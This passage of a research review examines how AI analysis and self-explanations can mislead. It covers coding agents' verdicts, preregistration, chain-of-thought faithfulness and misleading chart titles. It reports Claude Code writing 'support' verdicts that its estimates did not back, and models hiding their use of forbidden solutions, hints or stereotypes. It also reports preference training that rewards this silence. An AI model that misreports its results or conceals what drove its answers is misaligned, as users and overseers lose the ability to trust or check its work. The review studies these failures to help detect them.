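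It is also unclear whether more capable models are always easier to sway. Claude Code and Codex were both among the most capable agents of their time, but only Claude Code changed most of its verdicts.

### Decision rules fixed in advance

The simplest remedy is to decide what will count as support before computing anything. The choice of rule can greatly affect how often an analyst finds support for a false claim. Suppose that immigration has no effect and each test has a 2.5% chance of giving a significant negative estimate. An analyst who requires only one such estimate from twelve independent tests will wrongly find support 26% of the time. Requiring at least four from six reduces this to less than once in 100,000 times. Real tests on the same respondents are not independent, so the gap would be smaller, but the first rule would still be much easier to satisfy.

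Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to specify eleven things in each plan, from the choice of countries to the sensitivity analyses, but did not ask for a rule for turning the estimates into a verdict. Adding that rule as a twelfth item would take almost no effort.

Having the agent write the rule itself would probably not be enough. Most of the confirmatory runs with a rule ended in support anyway, perhaps because the rules were easy to satisfy or because the agent ignored them. A safer arrangement would be for someone other than the user who wants a particular result to choose the rule, and for a short program to apply it. The agent would then explain a verdict it could not change. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

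The rule should also allow an "inconclusive" verdict, because failing to meet a four-of-six threshold does not show that immigration has no effect.

### Preregistering for a model not yet released

Medical researchers register a trial's primary outcome before collecting data, but someone who analyses existing data with an existing language model can try many prompts before registering the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose committing to a model that does not exist yet. The researcher uses current models to settle on a procedure, publicly registers it with a list of acceptable future models, and runs it on the first of those released.

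Thomas and colleagues tested language models that label data for a study, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies. In one task, the models decided whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and presumably none were. In the other, they compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. The researchers counted a hack whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

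Most hacks did not work on the next model, so the protocol would have blocked 17 of 23 in the first task (73.9%) and 32 of 44 in the second (72.7%). When researchers deliberately picked the most promising combination, it still blocked at least 60%. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the latest model at the time failed on the next one. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for a new model.

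The diary result is less impressive than it looks because many of the 44 hacks may have been luck. With 100 pairs, a model that guessed at random would choose the second day at least 53% of the time in about 31% of attempts. Only two of the 44 reached the 59% that an ordinary significance test would require. Lucky results usually fail to recur on any new attempt. The experiment supports the idea that committing in advance removes the benefit of a lucky result, but it provides less evidence about how well the protocol stops prompts that reliably bias a model.

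The protocol prevents researchers from searching for a prompt that gives favourable labels, but a new agent could still fail as Claude Code did, by writing a favourable verdict about unfavourable estimates. The registration template helps because it asks researchers to state in advance how they will interpret the results. If they state a precise decision rule, anyone can check the verdict against it.

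### Reporting many analyses at once

Researchers can publish the search instead of limiting it. Miao and colleagues propose Agentic Bootstrap, a method that uses agents to run many reasonable analyses of the same question and shows where a reported result falls among them. For the immigration question, they combined 20 runs each from agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and no stated views. These runs produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed checks that included an AI review for serious errors. The whole set cost about $100.

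The position of a reported result is its m-value, short for multiverse value. If $t_0$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the set, then

$$m=2\min\{\Pr(T\le t_0),\ \Pr(T\ge t_0)\}$$

If 20 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as negative as the reported one, the smaller tail probability is 0.02 and the m-value is twice that, 0.04. Unlike a p-value, which takes the analysis as fixed, an m-value takes the data as fixed and measures how unusual the analysis is.

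The middle 95% of the agents' analyses ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 of the human teams. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical of the agents' set. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' analyses. They consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

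A low m-value has other possible explanations. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and a specialist may have good reasons for an unusual choice. If most agents make the same mistake, the best analysis will have a low m-value. The result also depends on which agents and prompts produced the comparison set, although a set made with Codex gave very similar m-values.

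In ordinary robustness checks, authors repeat their analysis in a few other ways. Thomas and colleagues point out that authors can choose which checks to report, so a hand-picked set is weak evidence about all the analyses they could have run. Agentic Bootstrap leaves less room for such selection if someone keeps the instructions fixed and records every analysis. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, combines a similar record with a test on data held back from the search. The test works well for forecasts, because a method that merely suited the original data will usually do worse on the new data.

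An m-value describes only the estimate, so it would not have caught Claude Code's main failure. An agent could report a typical estimate, get an unremarkable m-value and still call the result "support". Publishing the full set of estimates would at least let readers see that most of them were not significantly negative. If the plan included a decision rule, software could automatically compare the agent's conclusion with the estimates.

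## Models that explain their own answers

Readers can compare a coding agent's conclusion with the estimates it produced, but they have no such table for checking the reasons a language model gives when it answers a question directly. The answer comes from billions of unlabeled multiplications and additions, and the same process generates the explanation. If a model advises a bank to refuse a loan and writes that the applicant's income was too low, the sentence may describe what influenced the advice, or it may just resemble what people usually write about refused loans.

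A model's explanation of its own answer is called a self-explanation. Models often write it before the answer, as a series of steps called a chain of thought. The steps become part of the input for the answer and can influence it. Other parts of the input can also influence the answer without appearing in the steps.

### Changing one input

Researchers usually test such explanations by experiment:

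1. Ask the model a question and keep its answer and explanation.
2. Change one part of the input and leave the rest alone.
3. Ask again, several times if possible, because a model's answers can vary between attempts.
4. If the answer changes, check whether the original explanation mentioned the part that is now different.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. Gemma was explaining a program that included a function with two parameters, "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With max set to 10 and min to 2, it returns a whole number from 2 (0 + 2) to 11 (9 + 2). Gemma misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the program does, Gemma misstated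 the range in only 1 of 30. The names had therefore caused most of the errors. If Gemma had explained its answer by going through the multiplication without mentioning the names, the explanation would have looked sensible but failed this test.

The test covers only the parts of the input that someone thinks to change, and it can miss a real influence. For example, a model that copies a solution from its prompt might also be able to solve the problem unaided, so removing the solution would not change its answer. The answer may also change by chance if researchers ask only once.

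Tools that read a model's internal activity might one day provide evidence to check its explanations against, but three of them did not help in an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues. A language model was given a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the change would alter the response. It did no better with any of the tools' output than with the transcript alone. The output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the response, but almost never indicated that one had caused the other.

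### How preference training can reward silence

Developers often train language models on human preferences. They first train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) points out that the reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it cannot check whether an explanation matches the computation that produced the answer.

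They built two settings where this matters. In Math Book, the prompt contains a multiple-choice algebra problem and a list of worked solutions, including one for that problem, and tells the model not to use the solutions. In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about someone with a given job, such as a toolmaker. The prompt tells it not to rely on stereotypes about who does that job.

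To test which responses a reward model scores highly, Ferreira and colleagues had a larger language model write three responses to each of 200 Math Book problems: a wrong one, a correct one that mentioned using the solutions, and a correct one that did not mention them. The reward model scored correct responses higher than wrong ones. It also gave lower scores to correct responses that mentioned the solutions, but only when the prompt forbade using them. Penalizing an open breach of the rules is reasonable, but a response that breaks the rule without mentioning it keeps its high score, so training for high scores encourages models not to disclose the breach.

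Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, broke the rule even before further training. It solved 74.8% of the problems when the prompt contained the correct solution, and 56.7% when the prompt contained a solution to an unrelated problem instead. Only 1.6% of its explanations mentioned using the solutions.

The simplest way to apply a reward model is to generate several responses, in this case 16, and keep the one with the highest score. In BiasQA, this raised the share of stereotypical pronouns from 56.7% to 72.4%. When a neutral word such as "person" replaced the job, the share rose only from 49.1% to 51.5%, so most of the increase depended on the job. Mentions of a stereotype in the explanations rose less, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

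The Math Book result is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% while mentions of the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%, which Ferreira and colleagues consider a sign of greater potential for deception. But accuracy also rose from 56.4% to 78.6% without the right solution, so most of the improvement probably came from having 16 attempts to choose from.

### A warning attached to the response

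The proposed fix gives the reward model a causal attribution, meaning experimental evidence of what the answer depended on. For each response, the researchers run the prompt again without the forbidden input. If the answer changes, they add a warning to the response before the reward model scores it: "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."

They compared two rules for adding the warning. The broad rule adds it whenever the two answers differ. The narrow rule adds it only when the original answer is correct (or stereotypical) and the other one is not, so using it requires knowing the right answer.

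They then trained Llama on the scores. For each prompt, the model wrote ten responses, and training pushed it towards the highest-scoring one and away from the lowest. The table gives the percentage of explanations that Ferreira and colleagues counted as unfaithful. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer was correct or stereotypical only when the forbidden input was present and the explanation did not mention that input.

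| Training | Math Book, small reward model | Math Book, large reward model | BiasQA, small reward model | BiasQA, large reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Without warnings | 25.7 | 27.2 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Warnings, broad rule | 24.5 | 28.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Warnings, narrow rule | 22.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 12.3 |

Training without warnings clearly increased unfaithful explanations in BiasQA with the large reward model, but not with the small one. In Math Book, the increase was small for the model's single most likely response. When Ferreira and colleagues took the majority answer from 16 responses, the increase was larger, from 27% to 34% with either reward model. Warnings helped considerably in BiasQA but made little difference in Math Book, where the majority-answer rates stayed between 32% and 35%, above the 27% measured before training.

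Some of the cases in the table are probably due to chance. Before further training, Llama solved at least 24.8% of Math Book problems only when the right solution was present, but having that solution raised overall accuracy by 18.1 points. Llama must therefore have solved at least 6.7% of the problems only when the right solution was missing. The right solution should rarely make a problem harder, so these answers probably changed for unrelated reasons, and some of the 24.8% may have too.

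The warning also does more to discourage using the forbidden input than to encourage disclosing its use. The researchers add it to every response that seems to depend on the input, even those that already disclose this, so a model gains nothing by disclosing it. In Math Book with the large reward model, 4.3% of explanations mentioned the solutions after training without warnings, compared with about 3% after training with them. In BiasQA, mentions of stereotypes rose from 26% to about 30%.

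Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two controlled settings and that the method needs good altered prompts. To write these prompts, someone has to know in advance which input is forbidden and be able to remove it cleanly. That is easy for a worked solution but much harder for a hint of someone's social background in a long application letter.

### Hints in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

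Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The model switched to the wrong answer in 10,276 cases. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79% for hints supposedly obtained through unauthorized access to the answer key and 36% for hints that the model had supposedly given the same answer before.

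These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's experiment, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applies three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differ by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a method that first searches for key phrases found acknowledgements in 97% of cases, while Claude, acting as judge, found them in 54%. A chain of thought such as "the professor suggests B, but I will work it out myself" mentions the hint without stating that the answer depends on it. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the key-phrase method and seventh when Claude was the judge.

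People who read only the final answer are even less likely to learn about the hint. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87% of chains of thought but only 29% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. Any short text about a large computation must omit something. They had three small models generate many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the question's metadata or formatting, generating more responses hardly raised the chance.

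The 90% figure offers limited reassurance because a user normally reads only one explanation. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 attempts would mention it 89% of the time, but 87% of individual explanations would still omit it. The objection is also weaker when the model was told not to use the omitted input, as in Math Book, because that is the input a reader most needs to know about.

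Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 models in a situation closer to an assistant's daily work. Each model received information about the user's political or other leanings, either in the user's message or from a tool, such as one that fetches emails. It then answered a question, for instance about a county vote on resettling refugees. Some answers matched the user's leanings although the chain of thought recorded no decision to adapt to them. In every model, such answers were more common when the information came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

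Some of these answers may have matched by coincidence. Each question appeared with both possible leanings, so a model that ignored the leaning and always took the same side would match half the time. The average matching rates were between 43% and 58%. The gap still suggests that anyone who monitors an assistant's chain of thought should be particularly careful about information from tools. Telling models to state their sources narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four.

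### Predicting the next answer

Instead of looking for one omitted input, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on topics such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. A second model, the predictor, saw one answer and guessed how the first model would answer a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

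$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Averaged over five predictors, the gain was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11% to 37%. Self-explanations therefore contain information about how a model behaves, but are far from complete.

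However, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or make it swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which spared the women again, although its stated principle implied that it would continue.

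Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations were more useful, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this advantage as evidence that models have some self-knowledge that outsiders lack. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, so around nine tenths of the benefit came from reasons that another capable model could also give.

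Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter their own behaviour, and a different model trained on the same data predicted this just as well. The studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be right. The researchers also trained models to write explanations. The explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

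Larger models may explain themselves better, but the evidence varies by task. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models edit a text so that their own answer will change. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Mayne and colleagues found that size helped among small models but found no clear trend among commercial ones. Young found almost no relation between a model's size and whether it acknowledged hints.

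### Evidence of the computation in the wording

*Towards Computational Provenance* (Belay, 2026) instead puts evidence about a computation into the text itself. The experiment uses small models that take four numbers and calculate an answer in fixed stages. For the numbers 1, 1, 2 and 1, the model adds the first three to get an intermediate value of 4. It then multiplies 4 by 5 and adds the last number to get 21. Dividing 21 by 16 leaves a remainder of 5, and dividing that 5 by 8 leaves a remainder of 5, which is the answer.

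Belay then runs the same problem but replaces the intermediate value of 4 with 12. The next stage gives 61, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 16, and 13 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8. The model still answers 5, but it gets there through different intermediate values.

Trusted software records the intermediate value and protects the record with a secret key. The recorded value influences word choice in a set of short reports. Each sentence has six places where any of eight words would do, such as "Here" or "Now" at the beginning, and each intermediate value makes four of the eight slightly more likely. A run produces eight reports with 24 such choices each, and a detector uses these 192 choices to work out which intermediate value the model used.

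Belay tested this on two kinds of model, using 128 pairs of runs for each in a public test and another 128 in a sealed one. The detector identified the right value in every run. The two reports in each pair give the same figures for every stage, but the runs' intermediate values differ, so the figures can't be right for both. The evidence about the real computation is in the choice of synonyms, which an ordinary reader would not notice.

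Belay describes the work as a proof of concept. The models had to pass through the intermediate values because Belay designed and trained them that way. Belay trained other models only to give the right answer. They learned to do so perfectly, but simple tests of one model's internal activity could not reliably find the intermediate value. A large language model may have no such value to record. The reports also follow a fixed template, and Belay has not tested whether the pattern would remain after editing or paraphrasing.

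The method also requires the recording software and the secret keys to be secure. Belay notes that if a separate file can accompany the text, an authenticated record of the intermediate value would be simpler and stronger evidence than the pattern of words.

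## Whether readers notice when text and results disagree

A chart's title is much easier to check than a model's account of its own reasoning, because the title sits directly above the result and comparing them takes a few seconds. If seeing both were enough to protect readers from misleading text, it should protect them from misleading chart titles.

### Two accurate titles for one chart

Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018), in *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, showed 104 Americans two charts, each of which supported opposite arguments. One compared the number of Syrian refugees in several countries. The United States ranked third by number but last as a share of its population. The other showed the US defence budget, which had risen in inflation-adjusted dollars but fallen as a share of the economy. Each chart appeared with one of two titles. The budget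 chart's title described either the rise in dollars or the fall as a share of the economy. All four titles described real features of the data, so they could mislead only by what they left out.

Participants had at least 30 seconds to look at each chart and then answered factual questions about it. With the chart hidden, they wrote its main message. About half of the 198 answers were neutral, but of the 101 that favored one side, 77 favored the same side as the title. One participant gave the title's content as the chart's main message, then wrote that the title "was not important enough to save to memory".

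When the chart reappeared, between 80% and 89% of participants called the information neutral, depending on how the title fitted their own views. Nearly half explained at least once that it simply presented statistics. The figures were accurate, but the title included only a selection of them. The choice of title had no significant effect on participants' opinions about refugees or defence spending, so remembering a chart one-sidedly does not necessarily change people's political opinions.

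### Titles that do not match the chart

Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2019), in *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment*, made the mismatch more obvious. They edited the same charts and recruited 200 new participants. Half saw charts in which the data behind the title had faded to pale dotted lines or bars, while the opposing data stood out. For the other half, the data behind the title were missing altogether, so a title about rising defence spending could appear above a single falling line. The table gives the main messages people recalled, with the 2018 results in the first row:

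| What the chart showed | Title's side | Opposite side | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally | 77 (39%) | 24 (12%) | 97 (49%) |
| Title's side faded | 68 (34%) | 27 (14%) | 105 (53%) |
| Title's side missing | 64 (32%) | 41 (21%) | 93 (47%) |

Even when the chart contained no data to support the title, more people recalled the title's message than the chart's. The 2019 paper describes a large drop in the influence of titles, from 65% of answers in the first experiment to 34% and 32%. But the 65% includes every answer that mentioned material in the title. Only 39% of answers supported the title's position, so the drop was probably much smaller.

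The result depended on the chart. Among people who saw the title about rising defence spending, 22 recalled a decrease, which was easy to see in the chart's falling line, and only 13 recalled an increase. Titles had more influence with the refugee charts, which required readers to distinguish numbers of people from percentages. The experiment had no group whose title matched the chart, so it cannot show how many people would have recalled each message without a mismatched title.

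Most participants (72% to 87%) still called the information neutral. They were most likely to call the defence chart biased when the side matching its title was missing (28%, compared with 13% when that side was only faded). More people objected when asked about the title itself. When the data was missing, 40% of answers did not accept the title as appropriate, compared with 21% when the data was faded. Some readers therefore noticed a poor match without considering it bias.

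Kong and colleagues use "contradictory" loosely to describe titles whose supporting data are missing from the chart. Defence spending can rise in dollars while falling as a share of the economy, so a careful reader would conclude only that the chart gave no evidence for the title. A stricter test would use a title that the chart's own figures refuted, such as "Defence spending rises as a share of the economy" above the falling line.

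Readers who notice a conflict may still trust the text over the data. One participant, who agreed with a title about rising defence spending, accused the chart of "choosing a measure that will produce a trend line that decreases".

A more recent study used real news charts but could not isolate the effect of their titles. In *How Does Title Framing Influence Pattern Identification in Line Charts?*, Lim, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people up to 15 seconds to name the pattern in each of 50 charts. For nine of the ten charts with titles of 11 words or more, most people named the pattern the researchers considered intended. But each chart had only one title, so the charts with long titles may have been clearer to begin with. The researchers had also used the accompanying article's title and text to decide which pattern was intended, so some agreement between titles and answers was likely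 from the start.

### Recognizing the author's side

Readers notice more when asked directly which side the author favours. In *The Role of Text in Visualizations*, Stokes, Bearfield and Hearst (2023) ran two experiments with 640 and 660 people. Their charts showed a contest between two groups, with Blue always ahead but Green gaining. A title or a note beside the data favoured one group. Participants predicted the winner and judged which group the author favoured.

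The text had little effect on predictions. Depending on the experiment and type of chart, 51% to 58% of predictions agreed with it, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Participants identified the side the text favoured 62% to 71% of the time.

Some of those correct answers must have been guesses. In the second experiment, people correctly identified which side a note favoured 82% of the time for openly partisan notes such as "This is Green's year!" and 60% of the time for milder ones such as "Blue has won the past three years". If everyone who did not recognize the slant guessed, and half guessed right, then about 64% of readers recognized the partisan slant and 19% recognized the mild one. The titles about refugees and defence were closer to the mild notes, which may be why so few people objected to them.

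People also rated the author as more biased when the text disagreed with their own prediction. The differences were small (1.2 and 2.0 points on a scale that ran to 25 in each direction), but they mean that the ratings partly reflected whether readers agreed with the text.

Stokes and colleagues suggest that predicting an outcome and summarizing a chart may depend on different mental processes. Readers have to look at the data to predict the outcome, but they can give the main message by repeating the chart's title. Text could therefore distort what people remember about a result without affecting a decision they make while looking at the chart.

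### Explanations for wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested whether readers trust a wrong answer less when it comes with a convincing explanation. The 205 participants were given 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to law, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation by a Llama model. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating, such as the explanation or their own knowledge.

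About 65% of ratings rested mainly on the explanation. Among these, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones. The difference of 0.06 was not significant, and a rough 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.16, so any real difference was probably small. (The calculation treats one person's ratings as independent of each other, which makes the interval somewhat too narrow.)

The paper's abstract reports nearly identical trust in right and wrong answers but omits that the figures exclude everyone who gave another reason for their rating. This matters because participants who knew that an answer was wrong would probably cite that knowledge as the reason for a low rating. Ratings based on knowledge averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones. Across all ratings, correct answers averaged about 0.37 points higher. That gap is small on a seven-point scale, but it shows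 that participants as a whole did distinguish between right and wrong answers.

The subject made a large difference:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

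On easy questions, people's trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for correct ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. The explanations therefore did little to help readers spot errors they could not have spotted on their own.

People aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than correct ones, compared with 1.07 points less among the small group aged 65 and over. The gap was 0.19 among people with less formal education and nearly 0.6 among those with a bachelor's or master's degree. Fan and colleagues also consider people who already trusted AI especially vulnerable. That group trusted wrong answers more than other participants did (4.61 on average), but its gap was also large because its average trust in correct answers was 5.78. Whether it was the most vulnerable depends on whether the level of trust in wrong answers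 or the gap matters more.

These explanations were more convincing than average, because the researchers had discarded those that a language model rated least trustworthy. The participants also rated their trust without having to act on any answer.

### From good narratives to good decisions

A narrative can be accurate, clear and highly rated without helping anyone decide anything. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested this with the forecasts of a French household's electricity use from their earlier study, in which language models had given high marks to narratives of SHAP values. This time two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for readers and performed tasks with and without the narratives:

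| Task | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of a forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changing an input would change the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate an error after studying five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a forecast from normal data as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
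| Recognize a forecast from distorted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows is significant, but Lukassen and colleagues go beyond the data in concluding that the narratives are not useful. Three of the four differences favour the narratives, and the intervals are wide. In the third row, the odds of a correct answer with a narrative could be anything from 0.79 to 2.37 times the odds without one. These null results look more like a product of low statistical power than evidence that the narratives don't help.

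The last row is stronger evidence. The researchers distorted the data by lowering the household's past consumption in cold weeks and raising it in warm weeks. They then ran the forecasting model on the false figures, calculated new SHAP values and had the language models describe them. With these narratives, the stand-in readers caught half as many unreliable forecasts. The narratives described the SHAP values accurately, so comparing them with the table would have revealed no errors. But a plausible explanation of a forecast gave the readers less reason to ask whether the household could really have used so little electricity in January.

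Lukassen and colleagues also gave readers a narrative about a different week. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 with no narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. They infer that the mere presence of text raises confidence. That may be true, but the differences are tiny, and the increase for the wrong narrative was not quite significant (p = 0.051).

These readers were the same two language models that had written the narratives. An experiment with people suggests something similar. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to decide whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw the person's details and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some also saw GPT-4o's explanation, in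 neutral or persuasive wording.

The explanations made no detectable difference to the accuracy of people's decisions. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Although the predictions were usually right, following them more often did not improve accuracy, apparently because people also followed more of the wrong ones. However, Marusich and colleagues found this pattern in an analysis they had not planned.

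Explanations may have benefits besides better decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite a later version of the XAIstories research in which people understood a model's reasoning much better from stories than from raw SHAP values, but agreed with its predictions no more often. An applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan may need only that understanding.

### Experts, stakes and warnings

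Most participants in these experiments were members of the public working quickly. Those in the trust experiment took an average of 45 minutes to answer 40 questions and some questionnaires, or about a minute per question. A credit analyst who had an hour to study a SHAP table might catch much more. Expertise alone does not fully protect readers, since spin shifted the ratings of clinicians who read abstracts in their own field. However, those clinicians did not have the full results to check.

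The experiments also paid participants the same amount whether or not they made mistakes: $6 in the title experiments and $5 in the experiment on GPT-4o's predictions. Someone deciding on a medical treatment has more reason to check the text, but may also be more likely to defer to an explanation that sounds expert.

The title experiments also didn't warn anyone that a title might mislead. Warnings reduced the effect of spin on language models, but that is weak evidence about people. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) comes closer to a realistic test. Its researchers asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in a language model's data analyses, told them that some flaws would be hard to notice, and offered a bonus to the three who did best. Ten people are too few to measure how much the warning helped. A larger experiment could randomly assign the warning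 and count both the errors that readers catch and the correct statements that they wrongly reject.

### Interfaces that help readers check

Kong and colleagues suggest that social networks could display an alternative title next to a slanted one. Lukassen and colleagues propose showing readers a separate warning about unusual data before the narrative. Neither group has tested its idea.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested an interface for chatbots that analyse records of website visits. In their example, a chatbot reports that 31.30% of an online shop's users in South Africa leave between adding an item to the cart and starting to pay. The chatbot calculated this as a share of all the shop's mobile visitors from South Africa, by subtracting the 36% who started to pay from the 67.3% who added an item. A manager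 could easily take it as a percentage of only those who had added an item, about 47% of whom left.

Many chatbots let users see the code behind such a figure, but this manager cannot program. In the new interface, pointing at the figure opens a panel that lists each step of the calculation in words, with its result.

Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each, who judged a chatbot's claims with the panel, with code or with no explanation. In the first, every claim was correct, and people rated the claims more accurate with the panel than with no explanation. In the second, some claims contained deliberate errors, and people rated those claims less accurate with the panel than with code or no explanation. If the panel had merely made the chatbot look more trustworthy, ratings of the false claims should have risen too.

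The explanations in the trust experiment did not produce this pattern. One likely reason is that readers can compare the panel's intermediate results with the claim, whereas a fluent explanation gives them only more claims. The panel shows how the chatbot reached the figures in its answer, but it would not reveal an important result that the chatbot had left out.

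## Tying numbers and claims in a text to their source

The chatbot panel that Law and colleagues tested lists the steps of a calculation and leaves readers to compare them with the text. Software can do part of that comparison. It can calculate a number while building the document, recalculate a published number, or compare a number with a stored record before displaying it. These methods are better at catching false numbers than at checking the words around them.

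### Documents that calculate their own numbers

Analysts traditionally run an analysis first and then copy the results into a report, where they may mistype a number or forget to update it. Leisch (2002), in *Sweave, Part I*, describes Sweave, a tool that removes the copying. An author writes prose and code in the statistical language R in one file, and Sweave runs the code and inserts the results into the finished document. In Leisch's example, three short expressions in the file produce the numbers in "144 cats (47 female, 97 male)". If the data change, running Sweave again updates the numbers. Later tools such as knitr and Quarto grew out of Sweave, according to Peng (2025) in *Tooling for Reproducible Research*.

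The same example contains a mistake that Sweave could not prevent. The next sentence describes a regression of heart weight "by sex and gender", but the code below it uses body weight and sex. The author typed that description by hand, so Sweave printed it unchanged.

An author can also insert the wrong result. *Not An Introduction to knitr* fits a line to data on cars' speeds and stopping distances, with an intercept of −17.579 and a slope of 3.932. An author who wanted the slope but inserted the first coefficient, which is the intercept, would tell readers that faster cars stop in shorter distances. The number would still come from the analysis, and every update would repeat the mistake.

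Self-computing documents prevent copying errors but not unsupported verdicts, selective reporting, misleading tone or invented causes. They also reproduce bad analyses. Peng recalls a 2006 paper by Potti and colleagues whose results the statisticians Baggerly and Coombes could reproduce only by deliberately introducing errors into the data and methods. Baggerly and Coombes estimated that this work took them more than 1,000 hours. A fully reproducible document would have saved them time but produced the same wrong result.

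### Recalculating published tests

A program called statcheck checks p-values in articles that other people have written. Psychologists usually report a test in a standard form, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", where 2.0 is the test statistic and 28 is the degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size. These two numbers determine the p-value, so statcheck can extract them, recalculate p and compare the result with the reported p-value.

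In this example the program accepts the result, even though p comes out at 0.055, which seems to contradict the report. The author may have rounded the test statistic from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, which allows p-values from 0.0498 to 0.0613.

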